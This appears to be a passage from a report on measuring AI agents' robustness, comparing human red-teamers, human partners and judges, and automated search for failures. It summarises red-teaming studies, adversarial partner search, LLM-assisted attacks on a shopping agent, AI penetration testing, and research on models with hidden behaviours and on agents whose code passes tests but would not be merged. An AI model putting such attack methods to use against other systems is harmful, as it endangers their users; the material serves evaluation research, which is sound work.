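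They also give no stopping rule. They interpret the rise from 33 to 52 attempts as more effort by testers against the trained model. But if testers stopped as soon as they succeeded, the easier model would have had fewer attempts anyway. They don't report hours either, and one attempt might take ten seconds or ten minutes. Ten tasks for each of 127 workers would make 1,270, but the results cover 804. If workers abandoned the missing tasks, the success rates could be too high.

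*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that people also found failures in every scenario of a 2025 competition where fixed tests had found none.

### What has to stay the same

Before comparing two effort scores, an evaluator has to check that they measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Comparison requires valid measurement* about the share of attempts that break a language model. In a medical trial, they explain, it would be invalid to compare a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate, but similar mismatches are common in tests of AI systems.

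Retries can easily create such a mismatch. If an agent fails on 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. One evaluator could report 1% and another 39% for the same agent. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that evaluators should also specify what counts as a success, which goals the testers pursue, what the testers know and can use, and who judges the results.

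*Skill.* Better testers make every agent look worse. The simplest solution is to have the same people test both agents being compared, in random order and without knowing which is which. That is impossible when the tests are a year apart, but the evaluator can include an old agent in every round, as Wallace and colleagues did with their unchanged model. Suppose this year's testers need 5 hours per failure on the old agent and 20 on a new one. Next year's testers are more skilled and need 2.5 hours on the old agent and 15 on that year's new one. Next year's agent is then six times as hard to break as the old one, compared with four times for this year's, even though the raw time fell from 20 hours to 15.

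This assumes that more skill shortens the search by the same proportion for every agent. Ziegler and colleagues' results fit that assumption reasonably well. Their tool cut the time by about a third for the original classifier and two-fifths for the trained one, so the ratio between the two times fell only from 2.2 to 2.0. This is only one case, and the ranges are wide.

Testers get better with practice, so an agent that they always test last will seem less robust than it is. They can also exploit one weakness repeatedly, so the evaluator should count distinct failures. For example, ten failures in which a cooking agent freezes beside the same stray plate should count as one. Publishing when each failure occurred also helps. Three failures in the first three hours followed by 57 hours without any give the same average as failures at hours 20, 40 and 60, but they suggest that the testers quickly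 ran out of easy finds.

Testers with nothing to gain may stop trying, and their failures could then be mistaken for evidence that the agent is robust. To keep testers motivated, Guo and colleagues set up a bounty pool for each combination of system and task type. They added $30 for each tester assigned to the combination and split the total among those who succeeded. Most combinations had 17 testers, so the pool was usually $510. At the average success rates, about six testers would share it for the original model, getting roughly $83 each, and about two would share it for the trained model, getting $255 each. This rewards persistence on hard tasks and discourages testers from telling each other what worked. But if testers could tell which tasks were hard, they had more reason to persist with the trained model, so the study may slightly understate the trained model's improvement.

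The total search time has to include the hours of people who found nothing. Suppose two of ten testers find a failure after one hour each, and the other eight give up after five hours each. The time to failure is 42 hours divided by 2, or 21 hours. Averaging only the successful searches would give one hour. The evaluator should also fix the length of the search in advance, because two agents are hard to compare if testers kept searching until they found a failure in one but not in the other.

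As an agent improves, testers may start submitting trivial failures to earn their bounty. One member of Ziegler's team rated the severity of ten examples against each classifier, without knowing which classifier each example targeted, and those against the trained classifier tended to be milder. Measuring only the time to a failure of any severity would not show that part of the improvement. Measuring the time to a serious failure separately would show it, but serious failures are rarer and take more hours to measure.

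### A failure hunt in the kitchen

In Overcooked, the tester would play as the agent's partner and could also place objects on the counters before the game starts. Someone has to decide whether each failure is the agent's fault, because a tester can stop any agent from delivering soup by standing in a narrow corridor for the whole game. Two experienced players could watch a recording of each suspected failure, without knowing which agent was playing, and confirm it only if a sensible player in the same position would clearly have done better. A third could settle disagreements, as in Adversarial NLI.

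The software would save the state of the kitchen and the tester's moves so that the evaluator could replay the situation several times and check whether the agent regularly fails. Each confirmed failure could then become a new unit test. This would partly answer the objection that rescoring an old suite never adds situations to it, although a test chosen because one agent failed it isn't a neutral way to compare that agent with others.

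A modest hunt would be affordable. If 20 testers each spent three hours on a new agent and three on an old reference agent, the 120 hours of work would cost $3,600 at $30 an hour, plus the cost of checking. Three hours would be far more than enough for the agents of 2019, since Gessler and colleagues got them stuck by leaving plates on a few counters. If an agent fails only once in several hundred hours of searching, three hours would be far too little, and the evaluator might do better to have software look for candidate failures and ask people only to check them.

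Even a precise time to failure doesn't predict how often an agent will fail in normal use, because testers, unlike ordinary players, are trying to make it fail. Scores on hand-picked tests have the same limitation.

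## The case for scoring agents with human partners and judges

The most direct way to find out how an agent performs with ordinary players is to have them use it. On this view, evaluators should score an agent meant for people on its work with people, and any test suite is a substitute, used because it is cheap and repeatable. People can take part as partners, who play with the agent, or as judges, who review and rate its play.

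### How many partners it takes

Knott and colleagues used unit tests because their trials with human partners would have needed huge samples to give a clear signal. They don't give figures, but a standard calculation shows how the required sample size grows.

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a difference of 20 points, or one soup per game, between two agents. Scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 60, partly because some players are much better than others. If *n* people play with each agent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 60 × √(2/*n*). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for *n* gives:

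*n* = 2 × (2.8 × 60 / 20)² ≈ 141

That is 141 sessions per agent, or 282 for the pair. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take four times as many.

The usual remedy, as in a failure hunt, is a paired design, in which the same people play with both agents in varying order. If people's scores with the two agents have a correlation of 0.5, 71 people playing one game with each agent are enough, which is half as many games as an unpaired design needs.

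### What recent studies with human partners found

The study with 73 participants used this design. Zhang and colleagues assigned each person to one of two layouts. After a tutorial, each participant played one game with each of six agents, in random order. A session typically took 34 minutes and paid $11, so the 438 games cost about $800, or $1.83 each. At that rate, paying players for the 282 games in the calculation above would cost a little over $500, before recruitment fees, software and ethics approval.

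The researchers compared the game scores using a test that treats each agent's scores as coming from different people, which gave up the statistical advantage of pairing. The new agent's lead over the other five agents was still statistically significant. Players also found it less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with human partners on only two of the five original kitchen layouts, citing the expense of human evaluation. The study recruited 80 people, 40 for each layout, and found that the agent with the highest score was not the one people liked best. The top scorer had trained in the same kitchen it was tested in, but participants gave better ratings to agents that had trained across a huge variety of computer-generated kitchens. They rated one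 of these, which had never trained in the test kitchens, the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and it also bumped into people least often.

Jha and colleagues suggest that the lower score and the better ratings may have the same cause, since an agent that adapts to its partner will also adapt to a partner's bad plan. This complicates the case for measuring agents by their performance with people, because someone still has to decide whether performance means soups delivered or the players' opinions. Reward alone would be a poor measure of robustness, because a person who finds the agent stuck in a corridor will usually walk around it and carry on, so the score partly reflects the person's patience. Counting collisions helps to reveal these failures, and so does asking the partner about the agent.

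*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports a study with more games per person. Its 40 participants each played 35 one-minute games, covering seven agents on all five original layouts. The researchers hid which agent was playing and balanced the order across participants. The researchers' own agent scored highest on every layout, had the fewest collisions per delivery and was rated best for teamwork. Because one person's games resemble each other, the 1,400 games provide less information than games by 1,400 different people would.

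A much smaller study, *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026), shows both the power and the limits of pairing. Of its 30 participants, ten each played with a machine partner, and the other 20 formed ten two-person teams that each played with one machine. Every person or team played with three agents in three kitchens. The game moved on only after everybody had chosen an action, so slow players weren't at a disadvantage, but the study couldn't test how the agents handle hesitation in real time.

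Sheng and Paleja compared their new agent with two rivals in each kitchen and for each team size, and four of the twelve comparisons were significant. In one kitchen, people playing alone with an agent averaged 251 points with the new agent and 174 with one of the rivals. The corrected p-value was 0.0039, the lowest their test can produce with ten people and a correction for two comparisons, so all ten did better with the new agent. The other three significant p-values were between 0.035 and 0.039. The researchers corrected only for the two comparisons within each kitchen, and these three results would not remain significant after a correction for all twelve.

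The table shows roughly the smallest difference each study could detect on a single layout with 80% power, if scores had a standard deviation of 60 as in the earlier example.

| Study | People or teams per agent on one layout | Detectable difference, unpaired | Detectable difference, paired (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | 40 | 38 points | 27 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 36 | 39 points | 28 points |
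| *State Blocking* | 40 | 38 points | 27 points |
| Sheng and Paleja | 10 | 75 points | 53 points |

The real standard deviations probably differ, since the games varied in length and scoring. Sheng and Paleja found a significant difference of only 34 points with ten people, so either their players' scores were more closely correlated than the table assumes or they were lucky. Still, studies of this size are suited to finding differences of a soup or two per game, so they can show that one training method is clearly better than another but are too coarse to rank several good agents with similar scores.

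### Bots that imitate people

As a compromise, many researchers pair their agents with bots trained on human games. A bot can play thousands of games overnight, and every research group can test its agents with the same bot.

The most careful version is probably the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2; Dizdarević et al., 2025). It uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. The researchers trained models to imitate a large collection of human games, then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for moving too far from the way people play. They added self-play because a model trained only by imitation tends to play badly in positions that the human games didn't cover. They released only 3,079 human games, to encourage methods that need little human data, and kept the models on their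 own server so that developers could test agents with them but not train against them.

The Overcooked bots are much cruder. Zhang and colleagues set aside about 30% of the 2019 recordings to train the bots for evaluation, which gave them five games for each of four layouts and three for the fifth. A bot built from three games can't represent much of the variety among players, which was the reason for wanting human partners.

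Such bots also have trouble in the situations that matter most for robustness. In the 2021 experiment, even the best cloned models failed most of the state tests. If a bot gets stuck when the counters are full of dishes, a low score in that kitchen is weak evidence about the agent playing with it. The recordings also leave out the ways people adjust to an agent. Human partners can also report that they found an agent annoying, which these bots can't do.

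Bots have done well, though, at identifying the best agent in ordinary play. Zhang and colleagues and *State Blocking* both tested their agents with bots and with real people, and in each study the same agent came first with both kinds of partner. This evidence is limited, since there are only two studies and the winner had a comfortable lead in both. Evaluators could reasonably use bots to narrow a large group of agents to two or three, then test those with human partners.

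### Judges who compare recordings

People can also judge an agent without playing with it. This suits tasks for which nobody can write a scoring rule. Judges can watch a recording at a convenient time or skip the dull parts.

An early example is the 2021 MineRL BASALT competition, led by Rohin Shah, who also worked on the Overcooked suite. Its four tasks, set in Minecraft, were finding a cave, making a waterfall, building an animal pen in a village and building a house to match the village's style. Entrants received a short written description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function, because no simple program can check whether a house matches its neighbours.

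The judges watched recordings of two agents attempting the same task and chose the one that had done better. The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed to match players in online games. It estimates each agent's skill, along with how uncertain that estimate is, and revises both after every comparison. A simpler model shows the principle. Give each agent a strength, *a* for one and *b* for the other, and let the chance that a judge prefers the first be:

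*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If judges prefer agent A to agent B three times out of four, A is three times as strong as B. If they also prefer B to agent C three times out of four, A is nine times as strong as C, and the model predicts that judges will prefer A to C nine times out of ten, even if nobody has compared them.

Ratings like these have no maximum, which is useful once every agent passes a fixed suite. Two cooking agents may both move out of their partner's way in time, but judges will see the difference if one moves smoothly and the other blocks the corridor for several seconds first. The ratings stop separating agents only when judges can no longer tell which one did better.

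Judges' preferences between agents are relative. An agent that wins most of its comparisons may have faced bad opponents, so the evaluator should include recordings of competent people and see how often judges prefer the agent to them. Small preferences also take many comparisons to detect. If judges would choose one agent 60% of the time in the long run, an evaluator needs about 194 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split.

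### Automatic tests against human review

The best evidence that human judges find problems automatic tests miss comes from software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two on the same code changes in its August 2025 *Research Update*. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests the projects' developers had written for them. It passed those tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found none that a project could have merged into its main code without further work.

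Four of those 15 changes passed all the tests. One still had a fault in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original developers to do one of these tasks from scratch. The agent's work was therefore useful but still needed a fair amount of fixing.

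This is a small sample. If half of all test-passing changes were acceptable, all four would still fail about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project), and both projects have unusually strict standards.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addresses most of these weaknesses. It uses tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after the study adjusted for their inconsistency.

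To make this allowance, METR mixed in 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points lower than the scores from automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

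The adjustment is sensible but imprecise. With 47 human-written changes, the 95% range for the true acceptance rate is about 55% to 81%, so the model's adjusted score of 50% could be from 42% to 62%. METR acknowledges that its margins of error exclude this uncertainty. The adjustment also assumes that overly strict maintainers are equally strict with good and bad changes. Maintainers might also have recognised some of the human-written changes.

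Other features of the study favoured the models. The maintainers knew that every change had passed automatic tests, and they had instructions not to object if a change lacked its own tests. But the models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may be quite different for the agents of late 2026.

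The reviewers also gave reasons, which test scores don't provide. Some changes that passed the tests didn't solve the reported problem or broke something else, and others worked but were badly written. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than the Anthropic models. These details are much more useful than another percentage point to a developer whose agent passes nearly every test.

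### FrontierCode and how much of its grading people do

Paying maintainers to review every new model's work would be slow, so Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to write down their judgement in a benchmark, FrontierCode, which scores agents on whether a project's maintainer would merge the agents' changes. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

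Maintainers did not look at each change in the first version, although the measure's name suggests they did. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer listed what an acceptable change must do and marked as blockers the items whose failure would stop a merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted total of the items it satisfies. Programs check whether the code works and whether the change stays within a reasonable size, and a language model judges matters such as readability. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a similar arrangement for the next version, with hidden tests and a list of criteria written by a maintainer.

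This kind of scoring can catch faults that a test of a program's output would miss. In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program prints the same text either way, so an output test would pass. But if somebody later redirected the warnings, the lines would end up in different places, which the maintainer had made a blocker.

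The maintainers also had to test their own criteria. Each one tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, wrote a valid solution that differed from the official one to check that it would pass, and wrote four solutions of varying quality to see whether the scores spread out. These are good precautions for almost any hand-written test. Cognition reports 81% fewer grading errors than on rival benchmarks, based on its own analysis of agents' runs. It would be more convincing to have maintainers review a random sample of the graded changes blind, as METR did. If they agreed with the automatic verdict on 90 changes out of 100, the true rate of agreement would probably be between about 84% and 96%.

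A FrontierCode score is an automatic prediction of what maintainers would accept, at least if version 2.0 kept its predecessors' grading method. People did all their work in advance, spending at least 6,000 hours on the first version, so each new agent can take the test without them. This makes the benchmark more like a set of harder tests than like human review, and it shares the main weakness of such tests. A written list covers only the faults that its author anticipated, while a maintainer reading a change can object to a fault that nobody has seen before.

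### When the judges disagree

Human judgement is a poor standard if it depends mostly on who is judging. The clearest warning is that the maintainers accepted only 68% of changes that had already been merged. The yes-or-no question may be part of the problem, because the same maintainers rated about 85% of those changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. They seem to have agreed that the work was nearly finished and differed over the final details. When METR counted every change above the four-fifths mark as a pass, the models still scored roughly half of what they scored on the automatic tests, so its main finding doesn't depend on the strictness of the question.

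An evaluator can measure disagreement by giving some of the same items to two judges. The raw rate of agreement is misleading, since two judges who accept nearly everything will agree nearly always. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two judges each accept 70% of an agent's runs and agree on 80% of them. By chance they would both accept 49% and both reject 9%, so the expected chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is 58%. Kappa is then 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That would be good enough for comparing averages over many runs but not for deciding whether a particular run failed.

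Using more judges per item reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. Judges may be harsher if they know a machine did the work, or may prefer a cooking agent that looks busy to one that waits at the right moment. Evaluators can address the first bias by hiding the source of the work, as METR did with its maintainers. They can check for the second by including recordings with a known answer, such as an agent that hurries about while a finished soup sits in the pot, and counting how many judges prefer it.

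### Failures too rare for a human study

Neither pairing agents with people nor judging them carefully makes rare failures more likely to appear. In the study with 73 participants, each agent played 73 games with people. If an agent freezes in one game out of a thousand, a study of that size has only a 7% chance of observing it. If no one sees a freeze, the rule of three still puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 4%.

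Evaluators can get around part of this by staging the rare situation and leaving the rest to the human partner. A game could begin with dishes on every counter, or the software could ask the player to stop moving for 20 seconds while making a soup. Both situations come from the 2021 unit tests, but here a person replaces the scripted partner and the game continues afterwards, so the evaluator can see whether the two recover. The player also notices problems that a pass mark leaves out, such as an agent that eventually clears a dish away but then gets in the player's way for the next minute.

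Staging odd situations makes much better use of people's time than ordinary play. If 40 people each meet five staged situations with an agent, the evaluator gets 200 observations of how it handles them, perhaps more than thousands of ordinary games would supply. Around 100 independent observations per agent give an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 90% from one of 75%. Five observations with the same person aren't fully independent, so the 200 are equivalent to somewhat fewer independent ones, but probably still enough.

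The results measure how well an agent handles a situation, but not how often that situation will arise after release. The evaluator also still has to think of the situations, although human partners add some of their own. For example, a player whose kitchen is full of dishes may respond in a way the designers never imagined. Recordings of those games are a good source of new tests.

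## The case for machine search with people checking the results

People need time to invent odd situations, play through them and notice what goes wrong, and with a good agent most of that work finds nothing. Computer time is much cheaper. On this view, machines should do the searching, and people should spend their time deciding which results count as failures.

Machine search is also easier to repeat. *AuditBench* (2026), which introduces 56 language models with hidden behaviours for auditors to uncover, notes that human auditors are scarce and can't redo a search once they know the answer. An evaluator can run the same search program on this year's agent and next year's without adjusting for differences in testers' skill.

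### Learning from weaker agents

Random testing finds rare failures very slowly. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident to show that its car is good enough. The DeepMind researchers instead trained a second program to predict where an agent will fail, then tested the agent mostly there.

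A good agent seldom fails, so the predictor has few failures to learn from. One of their agents, which had to keep a simulated humanoid body standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes, or test runs. But it had fallen far more often earlier in its training, and those falls were already on record. The predictor, a neural network, learned from these records to estimate the chance of a fall from the body's starting position and the agent's stage of training.

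To search for a failure, the program draws a batch of random starting positions, picks the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and runs the finished agent from there. If the agent stays up, the program draws a new batch. Uesato and colleagues did the same with an agent that drove a simulated car, where the starting situation was the shape of the track and a failure was hitting a wall.

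| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Saving in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Saving in time, including training the predictor | 27 times | 61 times |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

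The reductions in episodes are medians over five agents of each kind. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training took.

The last two rows concern a harder problem, which is to estimate how often the agent fails (here to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence). Testing mostly in difficult situations exaggerates the failure rate, so the researchers corrected for it with *importance sampling*. If a situation *x* comes up with probability *p*(*x*) in normal use and *q*(*x*) in the tests, each failure in that situation counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure:

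estimated failure rate = (sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all failures) / (number of tests)

Suppose 1% of kitchens are cluttered, and a cooking agent fails in a tenth of those and never in tidy ones. Its true failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 random games have a 37% chance of containing no failures. If the evaluator makes half of the 1,000 kitchens cluttered, the agent will fail in about 50 of them. Each failure is weighted by 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, to correct for the extra cluttered kitchens, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, which is again 0.1%. The evaluator can therefore test rare cases more often and still estimate the failure rate. But this requires knowing that 1% of kitchens are cluttered, and as Knott and colleagues argued, nobody knows the true mix before release.

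The method can also rank agents that have the same perfect test record. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, and 36 of them never failed in random testing, which gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as robust as the one they could expect to pick with random testing alone.

This assumes that the finished agent fails in roughly the same situations as its weaker versions. An agent that used to freeze beside stray plates may have learned to cope with them but developed a new problem that doesn't appear in the old records. The researchers acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the new failures look nothing like the old ones. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. The failures they studied were also easy for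 software to recognise, since a program can tell that a body has fallen over.

Savings are much smaller when failures are common. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) used language models to judge which tasks an AI agent would find difficult, so that evaluators could run those first. On Online-Mind2Web, running a fifth of the tasks, chosen this way, revealed a median of 44 failures, compared with about 30 for a random fifth. Choosing difficult tasks gave poor estimates of the agents' overall success rate, as expected without a correction like the one above.

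### Partners who sabotage the game

In Overcooked, a search program could vary the partner's behaviour as well as the kitchen. But training a partner to minimise the agent's score doesn't work because, as Knott and colleagues pointed out, the partner can simply stand at the serving counter. No soup gets delivered, so any agent would score zero, however robust it was. This problem doesn't arise in chess, where an opponent who makes you lose is playing well.

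Restricting what the partner can do would help, but Knott and colleagues worried that a restricted partner might not resemble real people. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, propose a restriction that still allows most reasonable behaviour. The partner's behaviour must be the best possible reply to at least one way the other cook could play.

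A small game adapted from one of theirs shows the effect. Two cooks have to move around a kitchen, and the table gives their shared score.

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise | Partner blocks the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner who only wants to hurt the agent blocks the counter. The restriction to best replies rules this out, because blocking is never the best reply to anything. Against an agent that always goes clockwise, the worst partner still allowed goes anticlockwise. This failure is informative because the agent could have scored 1 by going anticlockwise too.

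If *J*(*a*, *b*) is the average score when *a* and *b* play together, the search for a failure of agent *a* becomes:

find the partner *b* with the lowest *J*(*a*, *b*), such that *b* has the highest possible *J*(*c*, *b*) for at least one cook *c*

Checking every possible *c* would be infeasible, so Lauffer and colleagues train one, using a method they call *rational policy gradient*. They call this third player the *manipulator*. The partner practises with the manipulator and is trained only to score well with it. The manipulator is trained to make the partner play badly with the agent, but it can influence the partner only through how it plays as a teammate.

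In each round of training, the program copies the partner and lets the copy take a few learning steps with the manipulator. The copy then plays with the agent under test. From the result, the program calculates how a small change in the manipulator's play would have changed what the copy learned, and therefore the score with the agent, and it adjusts the manipulator to lower that score. Finally, the real partner takes one learning step with the manipulator. The partner also trains a little with the agent itself, so that the agent doesn't score badly merely because the partner has never seen anyone like it. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

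On *Cramped Room*, one of the 2019 layouts, an agent trained in self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself, which is 12 soups per game. With the partner that the search found, it averaged 4.6, or less than one soup every four games. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to move clockwise, but this partner moved anticlockwise, and each waited for the other to get out of the way. Plenty of people would walk around a kitchen anticlockwise, so this seems to be a real failure of robustness, and the program found it without anyone suggesting it.

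The restriction also exposed sabotage that earlier researchers could have mistaken for variety. To get a range of strategies, some methods train a group of agents to score well with their own copies and badly with each other. On *Cramped Room*, two such methods produced agents that scored 220 and 240 in self-play but about 2 or less in cross-play, where they just stood in front of the plate dispenser. With the restriction added, the cross-play score was also 240, so this kitchen apparently has few truly incompatible strategies.

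A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that an agent is robust. In a coin-collecting game, one agent scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 with the worst partner the basic search found, so it appeared to have no weakness. A second version searched for partners with whom the agent did much worse than another agent could, and found one that lowered its score to 0.16. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that their training always produces a sensible partner, and adding manipulators made one of their methods about three times slower.

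The definition also has a loophole. In a kitchen where neither cook can deliver a soup alone, every way of playing is an equally good reply to a cook who never moves, because the score is zero regardless. Blocking the counter then counts as sensible with at least one other cook. An evaluator could close this loophole by also requiring the partner to reach a decent score with that cook. Having language models write many varied partners may be simpler, since the models that Chirra and colleagues tested could already write competent cooks.

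### Sharing the work of writing tests

People can also guide a machine's search as it runs. Ribeiro and Lundberg's *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022) describes AdaTest, a tool that lets a person and a language model write tests together. Ribeiro earlier led the work on CheckList, in which people wrote all the tests themselves.

In AdaTest, a person starts with a topic and a few tests. The tool puts about seven of these into a prompt for a language model (GPT-3 at the time), which writes between 25 and 150 similar ones. AdaTest runs them all on the system under test and shows the person the few that failed or came closest to failing. The person throws out invalid tests, such as those with the wrong expected answer, and sorts the rest into topics. The accepted tests go into the next prompt, so the suggestions gradually become more like the failures that the person considers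 genuine.

In one session, a user tested a program that rates the mood of restaurant reviews. The program correctly gave "This is not good" no chance of being positive. After a few rounds of suggestions, the user arrived at "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the program rated as 94% likely to be positive.

Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with a background in machine learning to find as many failures as they could in eight-minute sessions. The participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Another 24 people with no technical background tested a filter for toxic comments, and found about ten times as many failures with AdaTest as with an improved version of the Dynabench interface. The tenfold figure is probably too high, since everyone used AdaTest last and had already learned something about the filter. The researchers estimate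 that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold improvement.

The failures were also more varied. One bilingual tester looked for translations that got people's gender wrong. Working alone, the tester tried sentences with 15 different subjects, all family members or professions, and found 4 failures. With AdaTest, the same tester found 32 failures involving 30 subjects.

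*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that gave people more control. Testers could ask for particular kinds of test in plain words, and could choose "Not Sure" as a verdict as well as "Pass" or "Fail". They found failures in 26 topics, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the changes helped.

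### From sentences to shopping agents

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, applied a similar division of labour to testing a conversational shopping agent. A language model suggested messages that might lead the agent to give harmful or misleading advice, a second flagged possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted the report. The tester chose what to send, read the replies and made the final decision on each verdict. The 71 testers were students, most of whom had never done this kind of work. Each spent 12 minutes testing with the models' help and 12 without it, in varying order.

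The testers' messages produced the intended failure 4.4% of the time without help (11 of 248) and 16.5% of the time with it (51 of 310). With help, the average tester also tried more kinds of approach (3.3 against 2.5) and more categories of product (3.1 against 2.5). Still, 35 of the 71 testers found no failures with or without help.

Individual students gained variety from the assistants, but the group did not. Even without help, the 71 students together covered every kind of approach and every type of failure on the researchers' lists. An evaluator with many testers may therefore gain less variety from the assistants than one with a single tester. Some students also said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking and that they began to write messages in the same style.

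Other researchers have automated the whole process for agents. The tool in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) explores an agent, writes tests for it and judges the results in less than two hours per run. It caught an average of 28 of 32 agents with faults planted in their instructions, and 17 of 29 with faults planted in their tools. It missed some because the agent noticed the wrong value or worked out the right one. *SpecOps* (2026) reports a cost of about a dollar or less for four of the five agents it tested. These figures show that automatic testing is cheap, but planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

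### Are people still needed to find failures?

Direct comparisons support a weaker claim than the strongest version of this view, which is that machines now search so well that people need only check the results. Most of these comparisons come from computer security and ordinary software, where the target is a network or a program rather than an agent.

The most informative study is probably Yu, Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond Automation* (2026). Forty people, matched in pairs by experience, each spent eight hours looking for security weaknesses in identical copies of a computer network. Only one person in each pair could use a language model. The researchers also had the same model work alone for eight hours. After removing duplicates, they had 128 findings. People with the model made more valid findings and reached more of the network's machines than people without it, but they also strayed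 more often onto machines they had no permission to test. The model working alone never got into the internal part of the network.

There are still two reasons to keep some unassisted testers. People using the same model tended to follow similar paths, so a group of 20 is less independent than it looks, and the person with the highest individual score didn't use the model. The model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused this kind of work. A stronger model might have done much better without human help.

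Machines have a clearer advantage in cost. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested two versions of an agent called ARTEMIS on a live network. The cheaper version cost $18 an hour and found about as many weaknesses as the $59 version. The average American penetration tester earns about $60 an hour. However, ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness and move on, which once made it miss a more serious problem in the same place. The best human testers were more likely to keep looking.

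*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attempts to break AI models succeeded more often than manual ones on most challenges. Automation did best on tasks that required systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better when a task required a new idea. This difference matters for a saturated suite because the remaining failures may well be ones nobody has thought to look for.

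The largest gap between machine and human testers is in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), where tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 69% of 29 real bugs in Python programs and tests by people detected 17%. But the model had information about each bug, while the people had written general-purpose tests without it. The model's advantage shrinks when it doesn't know what it is looking for, as is usual in a search for unknown failures. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests in more than 200,000 files and found that agents covered more edge cases than people, who tend to skip cases when they are tired or take something for granted. The agents' tests were also more likely to give different results from one run to the next, and the study concludes that they still need human supervision.

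These studies give good reason to have human testers use machine search, but little reason to replace the testers with it. The evidence against machines working alone is also weaker because the studies didn't use the strongest models of late 2026. None of the studies tested a cooking agent.

### What people still have to decide

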